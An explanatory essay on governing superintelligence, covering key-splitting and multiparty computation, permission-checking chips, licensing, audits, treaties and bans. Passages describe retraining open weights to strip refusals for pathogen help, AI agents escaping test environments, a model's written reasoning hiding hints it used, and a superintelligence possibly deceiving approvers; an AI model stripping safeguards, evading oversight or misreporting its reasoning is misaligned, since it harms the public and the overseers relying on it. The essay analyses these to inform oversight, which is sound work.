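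MacAskill calls the proposal tentative and expects many of the details to be wrong. He thinks a coalition of democracies is less likely than a single government to slide into dictatorship, because each member fears domination by the others. A coalition with a monopoly could also slow down at dangerous moments. But he worries about bureaucracy, bad decisions and concentrated power, and thinks well-regulated private companies might avoid these problems better. Several governments could find it harder to keep secrets than one would, though he thinks secrets could be safer with government involvement than with private companies alone.

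People who want nobody to build superintelligence would object more strongly, because the project would exist to build one and its larger training runs would bring it sooner. MacAskill says he would gladly accept an earlier arrival in exchange for more control over development, including the ability to stop. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a more cautious version called MAGIC, a single international consortium that would do advanced AI research under tight security while a moratorium barred everyone else from doing it. Both plans depend on inspections and penalties to restrain rival systems outside the project.

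MacAskill's draft treaty is temporary, as Intelsat's first agreement was. Permanent arrangements would follow within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. By then the United States might have all the chips it needed, or a system that could design better ones, and its allies would have lost their main source of leverage. The allies would be wiser to settle the permanent terms before handing over the hardware.

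### Splitting a key

A country that hosts a data centre can ignore a vote. MacAskill would therefore encrypt the model's weights, give each founder part of them, and let the founders decrypt the weights only if two-thirds agreed.

In 1979, Adi Shamir published a way to do this, called secret sharing. Suppose the secret is the number 42, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 42, with a slope picked at random, say 10. The line passes through 52 at position 1, 62 at position 2 and 72 at position 3, and each holder gets one of these points. Any two holders can draw the line and read off 42. One holder alone learns nothing useful, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point.

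A scheme that requires *k* holders instead of two replaces the line with a curve of degree *k* − 1, which takes *k* points to determine. Requiring five holders out of seven, for example, would take a curve of degree four. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that fewer than *k* shares reveal nothing about the secret. The holders would encrypt the terabytes of weights with a short key and split only the key.

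The internet's address system has a safeguard of this kind. Seven people in different countries each hold part of what is needed to restore a backup of its master key, and any five of the parts are enough. But the backup would be needed only after a disaster, whereas a superintelligence would run continuously. Once the holders had combined their shares in a data centre, whoever controlled its machines could copy the key or the weights and would no longer need the holders' agreement.

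Splitting the key equally would also conflict with MacAskill's voting rules. The treaty would let the United States block any decision, but six other founders could decrypt the weights without its share. Giving the United States extra shares could solve this but would make the other founders more dependent on it.

### Computing without seeing the secret

Secure multiparty computation could keep the weights split even while the model runs. The holders calculate with their shares and combine only the answer.

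Adding shared numbers is easy. Suppose the holders share 42 as before and also share 8, using a line with a slope of −3, so that their shares of 8 are 5, 2 and −1. Each holder adds its own two shares, giving 57, 64 and 71. These lie on a line that crosses the axis at 50, which is 42 + 8, although nobody has seen either number.

Multiplication takes more work. If each holder multiplies its two shares, the results are 260, 124 and −72, which lie on a curve of degree two. The holders can find where the curve crosses the vertical axis by calculating 3 × 260 − 3 × 124 + (−72) = 336, which is 42 × 8. To keep 336 secret as well, each holder instead splits its product into three new shares, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. Each holder then combines its three new shares by the same formula. The results are shares of 336 that lie on a straight line, so the holders can use them in the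 next step.

A neural network consists mostly of additions and multiplications, so in principle seven governments could jointly run one that none of them could read, but it would be slow. If a model has 100 layers, each layer takes ten rounds of messages between continents, and each round takes a tenth of a second, producing one piece of a word would take 100 seconds. Moving the governments' machines into one building would make this much faster, but then one army could seize them all.

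The threshold also affects how many holders must be online, because multiplying shares from a *k*-of-*n* scheme with this method takes 2*k* − 1 of them. A four-of-seven rule therefore needs all seven, so any one holder could stall the system until the others rebuilt its share, even if a treaty gave no holder a veto. A five-of-seven rule would need nine holders, so the seven would have to use a different and more demanding method.

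### Chips that count signatures

A less demanding approach would let the model run normally, but only on chips that check for permission. Each holder would keep a private signing key, a secret number used to approve messages. Anyone could check an approval, but nobody else could forge it. The chipmaker would build the matching public keys into the chips.

To start a job, someone would write a request that named the exact version of the model, the task, the data centre and an expiry time. Each holder that agreed would sign it. The chip would check that at least five of the seven holders had signed this exact request and that nobody had used the request before. It would then unlock the weights inside a protected area and run the job. Unless the holders renewed the permission before it expired, the system would stop without anyone sending a shutdown command.

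This would add almost no overhead to each calculation, but everyone would have to trust the chips. The host country could spend months taking them apart in a laboratory, trying to extract the key. The factory could also have built in a backdoor. Holders could buy chips at random and inspect them, or require approval from two chips from different makers, so that an attacker would have to defeat both designs.

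The holders can't use cryptography or hardware to determine whether a request is wise. If they sign "design a treatment for this virus", they might be approving useful medicine or the first step towards a weapon. They would also have to approve broad tasks, because people couldn't vote on every step taken by a system that worked a thousand times faster than they do. Requiring a minimum number of holders to approve each broad task therefore gives them much less control than you'd expect from the number alone.

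### A network that would be hard to copy

In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, Ben Goertzel proposes using multiparty computation for only a small, crucial part of a superintelligent network. Goertzel, an AI researcher, has worked on decentralised AI for decades, now mainly with SingularityNET. He wants the network to belong to everyone but worries that someone could copy a piece of it, remove its beneficial goals and use it for harm.

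Goertzel's answer depends on making the whole network far more capable than any piece an attacker could steal. Let Cap be the capability of the whole network, θ the level at which a separate copy becomes dangerous, and Fork the capability of the most capable system an attacker could extract or rebuild with a given budget in a given time. He wants Fork < θ < Cap.

He thinks the best place to create this gap is in what he calls inference control, which means choosing the next step in a chain of reasoning. The logic engine in his AI framework, Hyperon, has a huge number of possible steps at every point. Computers can carry out the steps easily, but choosing good ones is hard. Hyperon would learn from experience which steps to choose, reasoning slowly at first and keeping the patterns that worked. It would then merge lessons from biology, finance and other fields into a general controller. A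 copy that had learned from only one field would reason much less well.

An attacker might steal the finished controller, so Goertzel would never store it in one place. Machines across the network would hold secret shares of it. When the engine had to choose a step, enough of these machines would jointly compute one narrow answer, such as which question to send where or whether to refuse a task. All other reasoning would run at normal speed on ordinary computers.

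Riskier tasks would need more approval. A trivial question might need none, while a question that drew on biology, chemistry and security might need approval from a set number of trusted machines in each field and from independent validators, as well as human review. Goertzel wants each task to need permission from the machines whose knowledge it depends on. The reasoning has to fail without those machines, so simply involving many machines in a task wouldn't be enough.

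This is a better idea than putting an entire model under slow encryption, but it works only if the controller is indispensable. Goertzel argues that there are many good ways to reason, so designers can choose one that is hard to steal while losing little or no capability. That may be true of Hyperon. But if an ordinary neural network could do equally dangerous things without such a controller, an attacker could use that network instead of copying Hyperon.

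Goertzel acknowledges that multiparty computation doesn't stop somebody from watching what the network does and training an imitation on it, as smaller AI companies already do with their rivals' models. He would limit outputs, audit queries and keep the controller changing. Suppose an imitator needs four billion tokens, about what it took to distil DeepSeek-R1, and each account can collect a million a day. One account would need almost 11 years, but a thousand accounts could collect them in four days.

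Rate limits therefore work only if the network can tell people apart. Quorums have the same requirement, because an attacker who can register enough fake machines can approve its own requests. Even a modest number of fake machines would be dangerous if the network picked a new panel at random for each request. An attacker with a tenth of the machines would have a majority on a panel of seven only 0.27% of the time, but over a thousand attempts it would have about a 93% chance of getting a majority at least once. The network would have to treat repeated requests as an attack or send them all to the same panel.

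Goertzel also says that secret sharing would not stop an authorised group from asking for something harmful. A single debugging log that recorded the controller in readable form could defeat the scheme. The protection would also be weak at first, before the network had learned much worth protecting.

Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, adds that a state might recreate the network's advantage outside the network, and that a system a tenth as intelligent might be enough to design a devastating biological weapon. In that case, if the whole network had a capability of 100, every part that could be stolen would have to stay below 10. He expects Hyperon to run on ordinary computers, without giant data centres, and most of his code is public. This would let many people take part, but it would also make it easier to build a rival from scratch and harder for inspectors to enforce a ban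 on superintelligence. Goertzel considers such a ban unenforceable anyway.

He discloses that he is building the system he recommends. His colleagues are still debugging the infrastructure, and he describes the mathematics as just getting started. The system is a promising research idea, but not yet a safeguard anyone could rely on. Nobody has shown that a secret-shared controller works at anything like the scale of a superintelligence, or that a network using one would outperform today's leading models.

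### Who gets a vote?

Goertzel admits that rich participants can capture a network that gives votes in proportion to investment. Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) provide evidence of how often this happens. A DAO is a group whose members vote with digital tokens, and software on a blockchain carries out the result. Most DAOs give each token one vote, so anyone can buy more votes.

Power in these groups is usually concentrated. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 342 DAOs in which voters who each had more than 5% of the votes on a proposal controlled 76.2% of the voting power. Average turnout was about 6.3%, compared with 70–80% at ordinary corporations. A separate study of 872 DAOs found that, on average, founders, developers and other insiders had enough votes to decide matters alone in about 7.5% of the DAOs.

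Low turnout makes it cheaper to buy control of a DAO. At two large DAOs, Uniswap and Compound, holders cast fewer than 10% of tokens in a typical vote, so a newcomer with slightly more than 10% could outvote all the usual voters. In 2024 a trader called Humpy bought enough Compound tokens to pass a proposal to send part of Compound's reserves to a vault under the trader's control. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed enough cryptocurrency to control a vote at Beanstalk, another DAO, voted to take its funds, and repaid the loan, all in a single transaction. Beanstalk lost about $182 million.

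A superintelligence project could avoid the worst of this by banning the sale of votes and making people wait before a decision takes effect. It could also use quadratic voting, which makes each extra vote more expensive. Ten votes would cost 100 tokens, so wealth would count for less. But someone who split 100 tokens among 100 fake accounts would get 100 votes, so the project would still have to check that each account belonged to a different person.

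Binding votes do have an advantage over protests. *Is Decentralized AI Safer?* (Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan, 2022) cites the example of about 4,000 Google employees who persuaded the company to abandon a military contract in 2018. According to the paper, management could reverse the decision at any time because the employees had no formal power. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons. Clifton and her co-authors worked for Algovera, a decentralised AI group, so they too had a stake in the alternative they recommended.

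They also identify a problem that would get worse with more voters. A group that discovers a dangerous technique and wants a vote on whether to continue has to tell the voters about it. If each voter had a 1% chance of leaking the secret, the chance of a leak would be about 7% with seven voters, and a leak would be practically certain with a thousand. A large public could still vote on general rules, such as which kinds of research to forbid, and leave individual requests to a small panel.

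States would choose that panel in most treaty proposals, but a state's share of the votes can be a misleading measure of its influence. In 1958, Luxembourg had one of the 17 votes on the council of the European Economic Community, nearly 6% of the total for well under 1% of the population. Most decisions needed 12 votes. Every other member had two or four, so their votes could never add up to exactly 11, and Luxembourg's vote could never change the result of those decisions.

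The founding countries in MacAskill's proposal have less than a tenth of the world's people, and he concedes that this is unrepresentative and unjust. India has more than a sixth of the world's people but would get only about 1% of the shares unless it bought more. Giving each person equal weight would be fairer, but the United States, which could build its own system, would be very unlikely to join a project in which it had about 4% of the votes.

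A small council also gives governments more reason to buy each vote. In 2006 the economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found that American aid to a country rose by 59% on average while it held a rotating seat on the UN Security Council. Control of a superintelligence would be worth far more than a vote there. If five of MacAskill's nine founders already supported a major decision, the government promoting it would need to win over only one of the other four.

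## What rules and enforcement would a world of many holders need?

A council that shares one superintelligence can vote down a dangerous request, but its votes don't bind anyone with a different system. If many holders each have their own system, restraining them requires rules that apply to all of them and someone able to enforce those rules. The rules would have to specify who may hold a system, what holders owe everyone else, what users and their AI agents may do, and how states can rely on one another to apply the rules.

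One case can test every part of such a scheme. A company trains a powerful model to refuse dangerous requests, then publishes its weights. Five people download the model, retrain it until it stops refusing, and ask it to help them make and release a pathogen.

### Who may hold a system

Under a licensing law, nobody could train or run a system above a set level of capability without a regulator's permission. The regulator would test the system and check the applicant's security before granting a licence, and could later withdraw it. The United States already treats dangerous germs this way. A laboratory that wants to keep anthrax bacteria or the Ebola virus has to register with the government, admit inspectors and have its staff checked by the FBI. Congress tightened these rules after letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001. The FBI concluded that the sender worked at the US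 Army's own biodefence laboratory, so licensing may keep out strangers without stopping a trusted insider.

A regulator can't measure a model's capability before the model exists, so lawmakers use computing power as a substitute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A hundred thousand advanced chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach that total in about three days. A site that size is hard to hide, and its owner has to buy the chips from one of very few suppliers, so a government could keep a register of such sites fairly easily. In October 2023, President Biden ordered American companies to report theirs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

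The register wouldn't reveal the five people. Retraining takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. If the model uses 40 billion parameters at a time, retraining it on a billion tokens would take 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations, about 1/40,000 of the EU's threshold. The group could finish in less than three hours on 64 rented chips. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who alters a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the alteration uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

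The threshold would also go out of date. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²² in five years. A hundred chips could train it in under two weeks.

Since 2023, China has required companies to register many generative AI services and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*). The EU doesn't license models either, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate them, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Britain has no equivalent, but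 a parliamentary committee there wants a single independent body with powers to monitor models and punish companies (MyJoyOnline, *UK lawmakers demand new law to address AI threat to human rights*).

Licensing would offer little protection if thieves could copy the weights. In 2024 RAND researchers described five levels of security for AI companies, the highest of which should withstand the best efforts of the most capable states. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin says it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. He thinks Congress could make companies fix this before training more powerful models, since members of both parties dislike the situation.

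Publishing weights gives them to people whom no regulator has checked, so publication would need its own test. Testers could retrain the model as the five people did, and the regulator could allow publication only if the result was still not dangerous enough to matter. OpenAI ran a similar test in 2025 before publishing its gpt-oss models. It retrained one to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that the result stayed below its own threshold for high risk.

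Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts related to biological weapons out of the training data for small models. The models then resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of such text, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. However, they could still use dangerous information in the prompt, and a superintelligence might work out the missing facts itself.

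All of this has to happen before publication, because a regulator can't get the weights back afterwards. The AI Act lets the Commission order a company to recall a model, but a recall, like the American order against Fable 5, would work only for a model that runs as a service. If 10,000 people had copies and police deleted 99.9% of them, ten would remain, and anyone with one of them could make more. The regulator also needs authority over the publisher, but some of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies.

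### What holders owe

Developers keep changing their systems after a regulator has tested them, so a licence needs to come with continuing duties. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. On 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and an independent board committee is to review compliance (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)).

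The accord sets no penalty for a company that misses these dates, though the White House has considered making it legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains of a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. She runs a firm that sells AI assessments, so she has a financial interest in the answer.

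There is good evidence that it matters who chooses the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to pick and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in which some factories were randomly assigned auditors paid from a common fund. A second team repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor, much as the Gujarat factories did. Illinois has put audits of AI developers into law, so companies at least can't drop them when they become inconvenient.

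An auditor who visits an AI company once a year will miss most of what happens there. The American nuclear regulator has long kept resident inspectors at power plants, rotating them every few years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. Evaluators could be embedded in AI companies in the same way, as METR's investigators briefly were at OpenAI. They would need access to the systems a company uses internally, because those systems could be where the company starts to pull far ahead of the others or lose control of its AI. Amodei included independent evaluators among the principles for AI legislation he published in November, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

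Holders could also have a duty to report incidents, as they already do in the EU. In November, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said companies had reported cases in which agents escaped from test environments, but the reports didn't give her the full picture. Her officials had learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). Companies therefore also need a duty to keep records and search them for incidents they would otherwise miss.

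Some lawyers think the AI Act doesn't cover models that are still in testing. A Commission official accepted this in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, but said the law does apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps within weeks, though officially it had sent only requests for information. For a superintelligence, legal duties should apply from training onwards, because starting them after an escape would be too late.

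The EU's maximum fine of 3% of yearly sales is large, but it might not be enough to deter violations. A company with €50 billion in yearly sales would pay up to €1.5 billion. If skipping a precaution saves the company €500 million, the fine deters it only if it expects a greater than one-in-three chance of having to pay.

Liability has a similar limit, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a shortcut carries a 1% chance of causing €2 trillion of harm. The expected harm is €20 billion, but a company worth €100 billion expects to lose at most €1 billion. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, so that companies would pay for the risk when the damages are still small enough for them to pay.

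Compulsory insurance could help too, since insurers would charge careless companies more. American nuclear operators each buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that covers, all of them pay into a shared pool of about $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a reason to care how the others run their plants, which would be useful among rival holders of superintelligence. But Congress capped the operators' liability, so victims or the public would bear any costs beyond the pool.

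Some lawmakers want holders to be able to shut their systems down on government orders. Lord Clement-Jones proposed such an emergency power in Britain, and an AI Kill Switch Act is at an early stage in the United States (TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). The British government has rejected the idea (Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*). A switch would work only if the system was running in the company's own data centres and still obeyed commands.

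None of these duties would stop the five people directly. They wouldn't hire an auditor or report themselves, and they probably couldn't pay for the harm they caused. An auditor or the fear of a lawsuit from victims might have persuaded the company not to publish. But the victims would have to prove that the company was careless and that the attack depended on its model.

### Users and their agents

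A company that offers its model as a service can verify people's identities before it unlocks dangerous capabilities, as Anthropic does with Mythos. Because attackers are rare, most of the people these checks flag will be honest. If ten in a million applicants mean harm, and a check catches nine of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else, it will flag about 10,000 honest people along with the nine attackers. The company could ask everyone it flags for more evidence, such as a letter from a university, but an independent researcher might not have one.

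AI agents that act for people could carry something like a number plate. Obadia (2026), in a plan for the British research agency ARIA, imagines agents that negotiate and check deals for their owners. A shop or a bank would want to know that somebody was responsible for the agent. A registrar could verify the owner and issue the agent a cryptographic identity, like the one in Google DeepMind's plan for a gated market. The business could check this identity without learning the owner's name, and the registrar would reveal the name only to a court.

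Attackers would leave identifying marks off their AI agents or steal marks from others. After a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that its speed and nature showed that the attackers had used AI tools, but IBTimes UK reported that investigators had not established who was responsible. Banks and cloud companies could refuse to deal with unmarked agents, but a register complete enough for this to work would also help its operator watch everybody.

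Investigators could also look for agents that are no longer under anyone's control. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists about how to do this. They concluded that the best place to look was traffic to the few cloud companies that run frontier models, because an agent that depends on such a model has to contact one of them for every step of its reasoning. They want an international monitor, independent of AI developers, to collect this evidence. But their methods are untested and reveal much less when an agent runs entirely on its owner's hardware. The cloud company's records might expose the five people if they rent chips, but there may be no such records if they own a few machines.

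In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be designed to serve their users only within the law, and to refuse to violate at least the core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Earlier scholars imagined programmers translating a few statutes into code, but current models can reason about ordinary legal language, so developers could train them to follow a much wider range of laws. O'Keefe and colleagues would also have legislators place legal duties directly on the agents.

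This could be a good defence against a president who wanted an army of machines to carry out a coup, because they would refuse to arrest the legislature. It would be weaker against a president who could change the law first. Agents would also face cases on which lawyers disagree, so they might refuse only clear violations and refer unclear cases to a person. This defence would not stop the five people, who could train this refusal out of their copy along with its other refusals.

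Hendrik Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, would restrict what AI systems can do and find out, however intelligent they are. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, models research as a search through possible experiments. A system picks the best available experiment with probability β. Otherwise it picks at random and finds a useful one with probability *r*, so its chance of making progress at each step is β + (1 − β)*r*. If *r* is 0.1, a superintelligence with β at 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and an ordinary researcher with β at 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, which makes the superintelligence about five times as fast. With these values of β, it can be at most nine times as fast, even if useful experiments are extremely rare.

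Required approvals shrink the superintelligence's advantage further. In Luuk's simulations of digital research, it finished 8.6 times as fast as the ordinary researcher when no steps needed approval, but only 2.8 times as fast when a tenth of them did. The advantage shrinks because both must wait. If one researcher needs 100 days to find something and another needs one, a ten-day wait for permission cuts the ratio from 100 to 10.

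The ceiling of nine comes from Luuk's definition of intelligence, since nobody can pick the best item on a list more than 100% of the time. A superintelligence might think of experiments that weren't on the list, or learn more from each one. It might also deceive the official who gives approval. The case for approvals is stronger where a plan includes a physical step that the system can't avoid.

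DNA synthesis is such a step for many biological attacks. Most people who want a long piece of DNA order it from a company, which can compare the order with known pathogens and check the customer. This screening is probably the best chance to stop the five people after publication, because it works whatever they have done to the model.

Suppliers' checks have been patchy, though. With the FBI's approval, MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software missed them. After repairs, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. But if each design had an independent 3% chance of getting through, someone who tried 50 would have a 78% chance of getting at least one past the software. Suppliers would therefore need to tell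 one another about suspicious orders. Machines that let people make DNA at home would need similar controls, and a purely digital attack wouldn't involve the suppliers.

### What states would have to agree

A country's rules apply only within its borders, and a government that restrains its own companies will worry that rival governments aren't restraining theirs. Two Cold War treaties show how much inspection can help.

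Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check. They declare their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors measure it, seal containers and install cameras. The agency aims to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium, before anyone could turn it into a weapon. Iraq nevertheless ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites. The agency later gained wider powers to visit undeclared sites in states that accept those powers. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

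The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran a germ-weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no international inspector had the right to investigate. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose commercial secrets. The objection had some merit, since the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons.

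AI combines the two problems. Chips resemble enriched uranium, while weights are more like germs.

| | Enriched uranium | Germs | Advanced AI chips | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount a cheat needs | About 25 kg of uranium-235 | One live sample | Tens of thousands for a large training run | One copy |
| Cheap to multiply? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Main source | A few large plants | Nature and many laboratories | A few factories | Anyone with a copy |
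| International inspectorate | Yes | No | No | No |

A treaty on training new systems could therefore borrow from nuclear inspection. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described how this might work. Chips would occasionally record a snapshot of the weights they were training. Their owner would declare every large training run, and inspectors would check that snapshots from randomly chosen chips matched a declared run. They wouldn't need to check many chips. If a company used 1% of its chips for a secret run, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one chip from that run.

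Chips could also be built so that their location can be checked remotely. A trusted computer would send a chip a message and time its signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds or less, the chip must be within about 500 km of the computer. This could show that a chip had left the country its buyer named, if the buyer couldn't extract its signing key.

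Many existing chips lack these features, and a state could hide a factory or data centre from inspectors. Inspectors also can't punish anyone. The atomic agency can refer a violator to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China, the two states most likely to be home to the first superintelligence, each have a veto there.

The United States and China have so far agreed only to talk. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The dialogue would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said the real questions were whether the text defined an "incident" and who would be at each end of the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in the same article that an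 arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this agreement. The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi said more generally that AI should always remain under human control. Neither government has offered the other a way to check that it is keeping the agreement.

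Even an informal channel could be valuable if the five people released their pathogen. Suppose they did so in an American city, and investigators found that the model came from a Chinese company. American officials might suspect the Chinese government, which would need a quick and credible way to deny involvement and offer help. But the channel would work only if both governments used it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, American officials requested a call with China's defence minister, who declined.

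A treaty could also help police catch the group earlier. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, already requires every state to outlaw attempts by private groups to acquire biological weapons. Governments could add a duty to share warnings about suspicious DNA orders or modified models. The warnings would help police find the people, though again not every copy of the weights.

States that joined a treaty would need a way to pressure those that didn't. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside it, which gave them a reason to join. Members of an AI treaty could withhold chips. The United States already restricts China's access to chips for its own reasons, and on 16 November it tightened its rules to cover chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. Bessent said China had ordered few of the H200 chips it could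 still buy because it was trying to develop its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. Withholding chips therefore gives a holdout more reason to make its own, and the penalty will lose much of its force if the holdout succeeds. Members would then have to rely on broader sanctions or on threats such as sabotage.

Burnham hopes for a wider agreement, a "Manchester Compact", at the G20 summit in November 2027. His four safeguards are human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of companies, and public benefit. The list doesn't include an international inspectorate, so the compact would be closer to the Biological Weapons Convention than to the nuclear system.

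### Banning superintelligence instead

Licensing makes sense only if some holders could keep a superintelligence under control. Andrea Miotti argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that no human could. He founded ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence but would let other AI development continue. He thinks slowing down would do nothing to remove the danger. He wants a coalition of strong countries, rather than a global regulator, to ban superintelligence at home and seek agreements with others. These countries would use their control over chips to verify the agreements, and would deter anyone who still tried to build a superintelligence.

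A ban would be easier to check than a licensing system in one respect, because inspectors would only have to find out whether someone was doing forbidden work. A licensing authority would have to decide whether a particular superintelligence is safe, which nobody yet knows how to do. Under a ban, rivals would also have no reason to argue about who deserved a licence.

The forbidden work is hard to define. ControlAI drafted a British bill that Alex Sobel MP introduced in September 2026. It defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because of its ability to defeat or get round the authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). This definition describes what a finished system could do, and by the time officials could confirm that a system meets it, they might no longer be able to enforce the law. In practice, the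 bill would therefore depend on its powers to monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources that could contribute to a superintelligence.

More than 70 MPs and peers supported the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The bill's second reading was due on 13 November. Mondaq expected it to make little progress because bills from individual members rarely become law without the government's support.

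An American bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would stop anyone from training or modifying AI systems that use more than 10²⁵ operations in training until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place, according to The Standard. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took about twice that much computing power to train, so the pause would cover far more than systems close to superintelligence. Superintelligence would remain banned after the pause ended. People who recklessly broke some of the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* compares to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

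Neither chamber has passed the bill, and members would have to reintroduce it after the new Congress meets in January 2027. Trump has said he opposes anything that would "stifle" superintelligence. Wiblin expects Democrats to have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but overriding a veto would take 290 and 67. He sees better prospects for measures that both parties already like, such as protecting model weights from theft and perhaps compulsory incident reports.

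An essay in the magazine Persuasion replies to Miotti that the danger is largely science fiction. It argues that intelligence isn't a single measurable quantity and that self-improvement will level off, as nearly every other process does. The same AI that designs a virus could also design a vaccine, so a ban might take away protection people need. The essay favors having independent experts test and approve the more powerful systems instead.

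The measurement problem affects any law that defines superintelligence by comparing it with people, as part of the American bill does. It affects the British definition less, because that definition depends on what a system can do. Self-improvement may well level off, but nobody knows whether it would do so before a system became uncontrollable. The vaccine argument supports narrow medical AI, which Miotti would allow, more strongly than it supports a superintelligence.

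The essay also claims that people can now inspect a chatbot's reasoning directly. But in a 2025 Anthropic experiment, researchers added hints about the answer to questions, and when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. This is a reason to doubt whether testers could tell which systems to approve.

During the pause in the American bill, retraining a covered model would be an offence, so police could arrest the five people for it before they ordered any DNA. But police would have to know about them, and the published weights would still be on other people's machines. A ban would do more to prevent the next case, by stopping the company from training a stronger model that it might also publish.

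## Who would keep the enforcers in check?

An enforcer would have to know a great deal about everyone to reliably find every group like the five people with the retrained model, and it would have to be stronger than any holder of a superintelligence it needed to stop. Many people want to spread control because they don't trust anybody with such powers. James Madison described the problem in 1788 in *Federalist* 51, where he argued that a constitution has to let the government control the governed and then make it control itself.

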